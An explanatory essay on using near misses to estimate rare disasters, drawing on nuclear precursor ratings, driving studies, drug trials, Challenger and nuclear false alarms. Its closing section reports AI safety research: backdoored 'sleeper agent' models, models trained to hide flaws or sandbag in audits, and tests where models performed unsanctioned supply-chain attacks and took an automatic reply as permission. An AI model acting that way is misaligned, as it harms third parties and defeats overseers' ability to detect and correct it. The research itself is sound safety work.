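On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, also a Babcock & Wilcox design, was running at 97% power when it lost the main water supply to its steam generators. The relief valve opened and stuck. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. When they saw the water level in the pressurizer rise, they cut back the emergency pumps, as the operators in Ohio had done. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve, and about half of the core melted.

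Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 incident, followed the Three Mile Island accident on television. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalls realising that the valve had stuck open, and his disbelief that the staff there didn't know about the incident at his plant.

Kelly and Dunn already understood that the problem was serious, so a better estimate of the danger might not have helped. They needed someone with the authority and the duty to warn the other plants. The NRC now sends its analysis of each precursor to the plant's owner and publishes it.

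### How analysts rate an event

Power companies must report certain faults and shutdowns to the NRC. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read these reports, usually 100 to 200 a year, and look for events such as a loss of power from the grid, a leak of cooling water or the failure of a safety system. They can also select any other event they think could have led to core damage. They set aside about 85% of the reports without further analysis.

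An NRC analyst examines the rest. The agency maintains 67 risk models that cover every operating plant in the country, as Coyne (2024) explains in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*. The analyst changes the plant's model to match what happened. If the event could itself have started an accident, the analyst calculates its conditional core damage probability, the modelled chance that it would have led to core damage.

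The invented plant from the discussion of event trees has two emergency generators, each with a 3% chance of failing when needed. If both fail, the operators restore cooling in time in nine cases out of ten. Suppose the grid fails while one generator is out of service for maintenance, but the other starts and the reactor is safe. The analyst sets the chances of the power cut and the first generator's failure to 100%, because both happened. The second generator keeps its 3% chance of failing even though it worked, because otherwise the result would be zero for every event that ended safely. The conditional core damage probability is therefore 0.03 × 0.1, or 0.3%.

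Other faults don't start an accident but make one more likely while they last, so the analyst calculates the added risk. Suppose one of two generators is broken for 30 days before anyone notices, and the grid never fails. The chance of core damage from a power cut is about one in 200,000 per year with two generators and about 30 in 200,000 with one. Over 30 days, the added risk is about 12 in a million.

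An event is a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if either is at least one in a thousand. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

For events that could start an accident, the lower threshold varies between plants. The NRC calculates the probability that certain standard disturbances at each plant, such as a complete loss of the main water supply to the steam generators, would lead to core damage, and uses that figure as the threshold if it is above one in a million. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 that had a conditional core damage probability of 6 in a million. Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the fire didn't count as a precursor. A power loss at the South Texas plant four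 months later did count, although its probability was only 4 in a million.

### The highest ratings

NRC analysts have also rated events from before the programme existed. These are some of the significant precursors on their list:

| Date | Plant | What happened | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | Fire destroyed control cables | 0.4 |
| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | Faulty instruments delayed emergency cooling | 0.3 |
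| June 1985 | Davis-Besse | All water to the steam generators was lost | 0.01 |
| April 1978 | Three Mile Island 2 | Steam valves stuck open after a shutdown | 0.006 |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Reactor lid had corroded | 0.006 |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse | Relief valve stuck open | 0.001 |

The Browns Ferry fire began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks around cables passing through a wall. It disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, and the operators kept the core cool with pumps normally used for other jobs. At Rancho Seco, a power supply for instruments failed. The reactor shut down, but false readings indicated enough water in a steam generator, so the operators were slow to add more and the generator boiled dry.

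Davis-Besse appears on the list seven times. In the 1985 event, equipment failures and an operator's mistake cut off all water to the steam generators, and staff had to restart equipment by hand outside the control room. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, reports an NRC estimate that without these repairs the core would have started to uncover in 37 minutes.

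Significant precursors have become much rarer. The NRC's list has 33 from 1973 to 1979 and 16 from 1980 to 2002. As of July 2024, the NRC had added none from later years.

### Results for the past decade

The first screening removed 141 of the 165 event reports from 2024. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth, a generator failure at Waterford for which the owner hadn't submitted an event report.

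From 2015 to 2024 the programme found 74 precursors, its lowest total for any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The number of precursors can therefore be a poor measure of risk, because one more event like those two would add far more risk than a dozen ordinary ones.

The decline in precursors seems to have stopped. The NRC reported decreasing ten-year trends in an earlier annual report, but Hunter found no significant trend in precursors overall. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, which equals the programme's record for a three-year period.

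Hunter concludes from the absence of any increase that plant owners and regulators are managing the risk effectively. The evidence for this is limited, because a test on so few events can miss a real change. If precursors had risen steadily from six a year to nine over the decade, the test would usually have missed the increase. Hunter also tested nine groups of precursors for trends and found one, a decrease at boiling-water reactors that was barely significant at the usual 5% level. If the nine tests were independent and the underlying rates had not changed, there would have been a 37% chance of at least one significant result.

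The NRC reported in March 2026 that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in the 2025 fiscal year met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", which include significant precursors. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* lists five reactors that needed extra inspection. At one of them, Hope Creek in New Jersey, the owner had failed to deal properly with water in the oil system of an emergency generator.

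### Estimating an accident rate

It is tempting to add up the ratings and treat the total as the number of accidents to expect. Suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years a country has two events rated at one in a thousand and ten rated at one in 100,000. The sum is

2 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.00001 = 0.0021

Dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives about 2 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, or one every 480,000 or so. This seems to measure the accident rate without waiting for accidents.

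The two largest events contribute 95% of that total, so it depends heavily on luck. If such events happen at random, observing two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000 reactor-years. The accident rate could then be anywhere from about 0.3 to 7 in a million.

The sum can also be far too high even when the model is exactly right. Suppose that the plant with two generators has 10,000 power cuts, and the generators fail independently:

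| Generators that work | Power cuts | Rating of each | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9,409 | 0.009% | 0.85 |
| One | 582 | 0.3% | 1.75 |
| Neither | 9 | 10% | 0.90 |

Neither generator works in nine cases, and operators fail to restore cooling in a tenth of them, so the expected number of core damage events is about 0.9. The ratings add up to 3.5, almost four times that number, because an analyst who rates a power cut includes the chance that any generator that worked could have failed. The total therefore counts the same double failure several times.

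The sum also leaves out events below the threshold and faults that nobody reports, which lowers it. These omissions may not cancel the double counting. The events also may not be independent. In 2024, a single faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania produced two precursors, one for each reactor it served.

The NRC's list gives a rough check on such sums. Its ratings for the significant precursors from 1973 to 1979 add up to 0.96, and one American power reactor, at Three Mile Island, suffered a core damage accident in those years. The ratings from 1980 to mid-2024 add up to 0.06, and there was no such accident. Both totals are close to the actual number of accidents, but one accident can't confirm a rate. If the true expected number for the 1970s had been a quarter as large, there would still have been a 21% chance of at least one. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco also supply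 almost three quarters of the earlier total, so the match depends mostly on how analysts judged two events, which they did already knowing about the accident at Three Mile Island.

### How far the ratings depend on the model

Analysts observe the event, but they calculate how likely it was to lead to disaster using a model of the same kind as the one whose accuracy is in question. In the power cut example, they know that the grid failed and that one generator was unavailable. The 3% chance that the second generator would fail and the 10% chance that the operators would then be too late both come from the model. If the operators' true chance of being too late is 30%, the rating should be 0.9% instead of 0.3%, but the event would not reveal this error because the second generator worked.

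The assumption about shared causes matters just as much. Suppose the first generator had broken down instead of being in maintenance, and that one in ten breakdowns has a cause that disables both generators. The chance that the second would fail is then about 12%, and the rating rises to 1.2%. Collecting more precursors doesn't remove such errors if analysts make the same mistake in every rating.

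The Davis-Besse valve event shows that a precursor's rating may not reflect its importance as a warning. Analysts rated the event at one in a thousand. Their list has 15 other significant precursors between the start of 1977 and the accident at Three Mile Island, and 11 of them have higher ratings. One of these happened at Three Mile Island eleven months before the accident and involved different valves. Ranking the events by rating to decide which to study would have put the most important warning, the one from Davis-Besse, in the bottom group.

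This doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, since the Ohio reactor was at low power and its operators closed the second valve in time. The rating describes one plant on one day, and doesn't show how often the same valve would stick at other plants or that operators elsewhere would make the same mistake at full power.

Models can also omit whole types of accident. The Browns Ferry fire has the highest rating of these events, but Coyne reports that only 23 of the NRC's 67 models include fires. For the remaining plants, analysts have to judge from other studies whether fire adds much to the risk.

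Defenders of the method can answer that precursors help to find such omissions. Coyne writes that one reason for the Lewis review's recommendation was doubt about whether the Reactor Safety Study had included every important accident sequence. A real event can reveal a sequence that no engineer imagined, and when analysts find that a model can't represent what happened, they change the model. Events have led the NRC to look again at shared failures, repairs by operators and the systems that safety equipment depends on.

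The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse supports both sides. In 2001 the NRC was concerned about cracks in the tubes that pass through reactor lids. The plant's owner agreed to shut down for an inspection on 16 February 2002, six weeks earlier than planned. According to NIRS (2002), a report by an anti-nuclear group, the owner also offered measures to reduce the risk until then, such as postponing maintenance on emergency pumps, and gave a calculated benefit for each. Inspectors then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Nobody had predicted this from the calculations about cracked tubes. But the corrosion was itself a precursor, and its discovery revealed the danger before the lining broke.

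Precursors provide much more evidence about the early steps of an accident than about the late ones. In the invented plant, a power cut in which exactly one generator fails should happen about once in 340 reactor-years. In a fleet of 100 such plants, this would happen every three or four years, so engineers would soon notice if it happened ten times as often. A power cut in which both generators fail should happen about once in 22,000 reactor-years, or once every 220 years across the fleet. Engineers would hardly ever see operators try to restore cooling without either generator, so they would have almost no direct evidence for the 10% chance that the operators would be too late.

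## When near misses predict accidents and when they mislead

The NRC can compare its precursor ratings with only one American meltdown, but cars crash often enough for researchers to test whether near misses predict accidents. A team at Virginia Tech fitted cameras, radar and motion sensors to 100 cars around Washington, D.C., and recorded a year of ordinary driving. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) compared 69 crashes from these recordings with 761 near-crashes. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, however gentle, and a near-crash was an escape that needed steering or braking close to the car's limits.

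The researchers wanted a stand-in for crashes to have similar causes and to rise and fall in frequency with crashes. Each extra near-crash a driver had was associated with 1.23 times as many expected crashes, so five extra near-crashes were associated with nearly three times as many.

Including near-crashes also made the estimates more precise. The odds that a driver was drowsy were 7.1 times as high before a crash as in ordinary driving, but with so few crashes the 95% range ran from 3.9 to 12.9. Adding near-crashes narrowed the range to 3.5 to 5.4 and lowered the estimate to 4.3, because drowsiness was less common before near-crashes than before crashes. All five risk factors the team examined showed the same pattern, so Guo and colleagues suggest treating estimates that include near-crashes as lower bounds.

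The number of near-crashes per crash varied widely between types of conflict:

| Conflict with | Near-crashes | Crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle in the next lane | 115 | 1 | 115 |
| A vehicle ahead | 380 | 15 | 25 |
| A vehicle behind | 70 | 12 | 6 |
| No other vehicle | 48 | 24 | 2 |
| An object in the road | 6 | 9 | 0.7 |

Anyone who ranked these dangers by near-crashes would worry most about the vehicle ahead, although drivers had more crashes with no other vehicle involved.

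One reason is that a near-crash usually requires somebody to react. Drivers reacted in 95% of the near-crashes but only 66% of the crashes. A sleeping driver doesn't swerve at the last moment, so falling asleep at the wheel leads to few near misses. The safety researcher Ronald Knipling reports in *Naturalistic Driving Events* that a sleeping driver was the main cause of only one of 915 events recorded in trucks, compared with 3.8% of serious truck crashes. In another truck study, recorded events were rarest just before dawn, when crashes from tiredness are most common, so a manager who used these events to measure tiredness would have concluded that drivers were most alert then.

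Knipling also points out that only 12 of the 69 crashes were serious enough for a police report, so the comparison was mostly between near-crashes and minor bumps. Fatal crashes can be quite different from minor ones. In 2012, 36% of fatal truck crashes in America happened at night, compared with 18% of those without injuries. A car crossed the centre of the road and hit the truck head-on in 18% of the fatal crashes and 0.2% of those without injuries.

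Some of the similarities in the Virginia Tech data are also weaker evidence than they look. Crashes and near-crashes correlated at 0.99 across types of weather, but only 0.18 across the events that triggered them. Most driving happens in clear weather, so even changing the radio station would probably correlate with crashes across types of weather. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated 2,000 near-crashes from a later study by severity. It found them useful for modelling moderate and severe events, but left the search for better surrogates for the most extreme crashes to future research.

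### Drugs that suppressed a warning sign and killed patients

A measure that predicts harm can still be a bad guide to preventing it. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that hundreds of thousands of patients a year took the drugs before anyone had tested whether they saved lives.

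The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. As Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, describe, it enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats. They then assigned patients at random to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. The researchers stopped the part of the trial that tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch gives the total deaths after an average of ten months, which divide as follows:

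| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

DeMets and colleagues write that the drugs tripled the death rate, but the final counts show it was about 2.4 times as high as on placebo, or about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. After one year, 90% of patients on the drugs and 95% of those on placebo were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Before patients entered this comparison, doctors had confirmed that the drugs suppressed the warning sign in each of them.

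The extra beats were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than the cause of death. The drugs suppressed them by slowing the heart's electrical signals, and slower signals can start a fatal rhythm where the blood supply is poor.

DeMets and colleagues give two requirements for a valid stand-in. It must correlate strongly with the outcome that matters, and a treatment's effect on it must capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Extra heartbeats met only the first requirement. Thomas Fleming, a co-author, gave another example in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Kidney patients whose blood contained more red cells were less likely to die, so researchers expected a higher dose of a drug that raised the count to cut deaths by at least 25%, but deaths rose by 30%.

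A poor substitute measure can also hide a benefit. Researchers testing gamma-interferon in children with a rare immune disease considered judging the drug by how well the children's cells killed bacteria. They decided to count infections too, and found that the drug cut serious infections by 70% without changing this laboratory measure.

The same problem affects safety measures. A trucking company that counts hard braking as a near miss could reduce its count by limiting how hard its trucks can brake, but it would then have more crashes.

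### Heinrich's triangle and the Texas City refinery

Companies that try to prevent disasters by preventing minor accidents often rely on a claim made in 1931 by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company. He claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 hurt nobody. People draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Guo and colleagues note that the triangle is based on the assumption that events at every level have the same underlying causes.

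If minor and serious accidents have different causes, a company can reduce the minor ones without reducing the serious ones. Suppose a chemical plant has 300 minor accidents a year, of which 290 are slips and falls and ten are leaks of flammable gas. Halving the slips and falls would cut minor accidents by almost half but would not make an explosion less likely.

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a processing tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled it with flammable liquid. A gauge showed less than 10 feet of liquid when the true level was above 150 feet. Liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken a declining rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents. That rate mostly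 reflected dangers such as falls and strained backs.

BP had better precursors to learn from. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most earlier restarts. The refinery hadn't properly investigated these events. Texas City is evidence against applying one accident triangle to every kind of accident, but not against learning from small events that share a cause with the large one.

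### Why people treat near misses as successes

In a 2008 paper, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses. They asked business students, NASA staff and contractors to assess a fictional manager who had skipped investigating a possible design flaw in a spacecraft. One group read that the mission succeeded. Another read that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. A third read that the sun's position was unfavourable and the spacecraft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in every version. Participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and much lower after the loss.

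In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely and that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Dillon and Tinsley told half of them that the rover had already driven through storms unharmed. About 75% of this group chose to keep driving, compared with 13% of the others.

If participants believed the 40% figure, the rover's earlier luck shouldn't have affected their choice. But those who doubted it could reasonably have taken the safe storms as evidence of a lower risk, since three storms without damage are about four times as likely if the risk is 5% as if it is 40%. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect sensible reasoning. The ratings of the fictional manager are harder to defend, because those participants knew that only luck had saved the spacecraft.

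How people learn of a near miss also matters. In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became less cautious after hearing that earlier storms had done no damage. This effect disappeared or reversed when they heard about visible signs of danger, such as a fallen tree that had crushed a neighbour's car.

### Challenger, Columbia and AI companies

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern in NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. For years, hot gas had been damaging the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. This wasn't supposed to happen, but each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters'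 manufacturer warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. NASA went ahead, a seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

Vaughan thought the people responsible sincerely believed the launch was safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on communication. Some people in NASA's many teams and contractors knew about the danger, but the organisation failed to combine what they knew.

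In January 2003, insulating foam from the fuel tank broke a hole in the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle returned to Earth, and seven more astronauts died. NASA's original rules didn't allow the tank to shed foam onto the shuttle at all. But investigators found that foam had come off in 65 of the 79 launches they had pictures of, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. By the rule of three, about 65 such launches without a disaster could only show that the risk per launch was probably below 5%, and a 5% risk is very high for a crewed spacecraft.

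Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They look for four causes: pressure to release products, false assurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps warnings from decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. Their evidence includes safety researchers who resigned in public and safety policies that companies write and enforce for themselves. They also argue that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next, more capable one.

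Barkett and colleagues accept that this evidence is consistent with normalisation but doesn't prove it. Companies might also revise their policies because they have learned something. The paper makes comparisons with three past disasters (Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX), so it doesn't measure how often organisations with these four problems have a disaster. It cites a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry examined. This makes it plausible that AI companies have the problem too, but it also makes the problem a poor predictor of which organisations will fail. For example, if 90% of organisations heading for disaster and 80% of the rest showed these signs, finding them would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

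The authors suggest that a better test would be to track how each company's safety policy changes. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety, but if they are normalising deviance, the rules should loosen after competitors make progress.

### The nuclear alarms of 1962 and 1983

On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The predicted impact time passed without an explosion. Someone had been running a test tape of a simulated attack when a satellite came into view.

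On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had probably triggered the satellite warning.

These events can support opposite conclusions. A pessimist can say that peace depended on one officer's judgement, and that another officer might have reported an attack. An optimist can answer that Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and that his superiors would have seen the same empty radar screens and also asked why an attack would involve only five missiles.

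To choose between these readings, historians would need to know what would probably have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, and whether his superiors had information that didn't come from the satellites. The armed forces could also run realistic, unannounced drills to learn how other officers would react.

It would also help to know how many alarms there were and how far each one went. A US Senate report counted 3,703 routine alarms in the American warning system during the eighteen months to June 1980. Another 147 were serious enough that officers conferred about whether they were a threat, and only a handful went further. These counts are useful evidence of how well the first checks work, but they provide little evidence about the last ones because so few alarms reached them. Reactor precursors similarly provide little evidence about the late steps of an accident.

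The number of alarms alone matters less than it seems. Suppose a historian starts with no opinion about the chance that a serious alarm leads to war. After n alarms without a war, the chance that the next one leads to war is 1/(n + 2), by the same reasoning as for a software developer's record of successful products. If there were two alarms in 40 years, this chance is one in four, and the estimated risk of war from alarms is

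(2/40) × (1/4) = 1.25% per year

Suppose that newly opened archives reveal 20 alarms instead of two. The estimate becomes

(20/40) × (1/22) ≈ 2.3% per year

Finding ten times as many alarms less than doubles the estimated risk, because each additional alarm is also another case in which the safeguards, or luck, prevented a war. The starting assumption is crude, so neither percentage is very reliable. But the calculation explains why an optimist and a pessimist can both see the same discovery as support for their view.

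### When the largest events don't follow the pattern

Even if small and large events have the same cause, small ones may be a poor guide to how often the largest happen. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, but some accidents cost thousands of times as much as the average one. Distributions in which such extremes are rare but not negligible are called heavy-tailed. A common example is the power law, in which the chance that an event is larger than x is

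(m/x)^α

where m is the smallest size counted. If α is 1, events at least ten times as large are ten times as rare.

Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of accidents costing at least $1 million will cost more than $1 trillion. If α is 1, the share is one in a million. If α is 0.7, it is about one in 16,000, or 63 times as large. With records of only 20 accidents, the analyst could easily mistake one value of α for the other.

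Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated that α, the tail exponent of nuclear accident costs, was between 0.5 and 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined, so an analyst who had seen only those 173 would have missed more than 80% of the total cost.

Extrapolation works well for earthquakes. Worldwide, magnitude 6 earthquakes are about a tenth as common as magnitude 5 earthquakes, and magnitude 7 earthquakes are about a tenth as common as magnitude 6. Seismologists can therefore use the frequency of small earthquakes to estimate how often larger ones will happen, at least up to the largest size the local faults can produce.

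The physicist Didier Sornette argues that some extreme events don't belong to the same distribution as smaller ones. He calls them "dragon kings" and thinks they often have their own mechanism, such as a feedback that takes over once a system passes a threshold. For example, a reactor fault may stay small as long as cooling works. But if the fuel overheats, its metal casing reacts with steam to make hydrogen, which can explode and damage equipment needed to regain control, as happened at Fukushima. Even an accurate count of small faults wouldn't reveal this danger.

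Sornette sees some hope in this, because a separate mechanism may produce its own warning signs. But dragon kings are rare by definition, so two accidents that look too large for the curve could reflect a separate mechanism, chance, or a badly chosen curve. A physical explanation such as the hydrogen reaction is better evidence than the shape of the curve alone.

### When a precursor deserves trust

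A precursor is most reliable when it has the same cause as the accident. Knipling recommends choosing the kind of crash first and then looking for events that resemble it, such as hard braking for collisions with the vehicle in front. Researchers should then check that these events and the crashes happen at similar times and places and for similar reasons, instead of combining every kind of near miss into one count.

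People also need to know how often the precursor could have occurred. On the night before the Challenger launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, the engineers discussed earlier flights that had damaged O-rings. Some of these had launched in warm weather, so the link with cold seemed uncertain. The engineers didn't compare the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. All four flights launched at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, as did three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 0.4%.

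Honest reporting matters as much. In a British trial in 1980, doctors gave lorcainide, another drug that suppresses abnormal heart rhythms, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47 others. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that severe rhythm problems were much less common on the drug after six weeks, but nine patients taking it had died, against one on placebo. The rhythm results covered only patients who were still alive and available for testing. The researchers thought the deaths were probably due to chance and didn't publish the trial until 1993, after the larger trial had shown that similar drugs were deadly.

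Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers adopt anonymous, no-fault reporting like that used in aviation. Such a system can make near-miss figures harder to interpret at first. Suppose there are 100 near misses and staff report 20 of them. If better safety measures cut the number of near misses to 50 and a promise of no punishment raises the share reported to 60%, reports rise from 20 to 30 even though the danger has fallen.

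Finally, somebody must have tested the link between the precursor and the outcome. Fleming described an analysis of 18 colon cancer trials in which the more a treatment delayed or reduced the cancer's return, the more it improved survival. But he added that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". Colon cancer's return comes so soon before death from the disease that measuring recurrence instead of survival saves only a modest amount of time.

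A link tested in one setting may also fail in another. With statins, lower cholesterol predicted fewer deaths, but a later drug, torcetrapib, improved patients' cholesterol and increased deaths. If a catastrophe has never happened, researchers can test only links between smaller events, such as whether minor incidents predict moderately serious ones. They then have to argue that the link also holds for the catastrophe.

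## Experiments on AI models in place of the catastrophe

AI researchers can run experiments that have no equivalent in a nuclear plant or an airline. They can plant a known flaw in a model, put the model in a staged situation where it seems able to do serious harm, and repeat this thousands of times. If the model misbehaves, nobody gets hurt. But it is hard to infer from these models and situations how a system that could cause a catastrophe would behave.

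### Models with planted flaws

Researchers can't safely keep dangerous models to check their tests on, so they make harmless substitutes called model organisms. These are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. The name comes from biology, where scientists study mice and fruit flies to learn about other animals.

The best-known early example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the flaw. When the researchers provoked bad behaviour and trained against it, the models could learn to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the flaw better.

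One model that keeps a flaw through safety training is enough to refute the claim that such training removes any flaw a model might have. But Hubinger's team put the flaw in their model on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one.

Later experiments found that the same training can weaken one flaw and strengthen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests methods that train a model on answers that a procedure has made more consistent. The researchers planted a flaw in a model, applied the training, and measured the flaw again. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, more often than it reduced it. A developer who tested only for reward hacking could have mistaken some of these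 methods for general safety measures.

### Audits for hidden goals

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier games. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden goal of reward hacking. In the other, auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs couldn't identify which models were deliberately underperforming. Such games are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play the same game again.

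Sheshadri's team therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 flawed models for it to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta makes freely available, with one of 14 flaws, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and bias against AI regulation. Half of the models learned their flaw from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models admitted their flaw when asked. A model that was good at hiding its goals wouldn't do this, so the team trained them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

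The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its flaw. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool gave the model the openings of many different texts, outside the usual chat format, and let the model continue them.

Another tool made a model write the user's side of a conversation. It helped the agent investigate a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent had rarely found this flaw by chatting, but some of the users the model wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it.

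The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. For the second group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group a future model with a naturally occurring flaw would resemble.

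These rates limit how strongly a clean audit could support the claim that a model is sound. Suppose sound models always pass an audit that catches 58% of flawed ones. Flawed models then pass 42% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 in favor of soundness. If the audit catches only 22%, the ratio is about 1.3. Both ratios would be lower in practice, because an audit would sometimes flag a sound model. The main experiment didn't measure how often, since every model in it had a planted flaw and the agent had this information.

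Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made 61 flawed models using seven training techniques. Researchers usually add a flaw after a model has finished its normal training. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the examples that teach the flaw into the normal training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, the flaws were often harder to detect with tools that examine a model's inner workings. They think this casts substantial doubt on using current model organisms (models with planted flaws) to judge such tools. Their models had only about a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

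A tool's failures to find planted flaws are more informative than its successes. If it misses planted flaws, it will probably miss natural ones too, unless the researchers trained the planted ones to be unusually well hidden, but it might find planted flaws only because they are easy to find.

### Simulated chances to do harm

Other researchers leave the model unmodified and simulate the danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after Mythos 5, an Anthropic model it was testing, attacked real people in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's study of the model, describes 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the model receives a cybersecurity exercise and has the opportunity to attack somebody unconnected with the exercise. The testers look for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other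 people rely on.

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its public release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that the testers used some scenarios for early trials and kept 90 for the measurement. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that it faced fewer tests.

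When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on other targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

AISI designed the scenarios to reveal this behaviour and switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block it, so the figure of 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack people in normal use. The comparison with Sol is more useful because it shows that a newer model can behave worse in similar tests. But part of the difference could come from how each model reacted to signs that the scenario was a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results.

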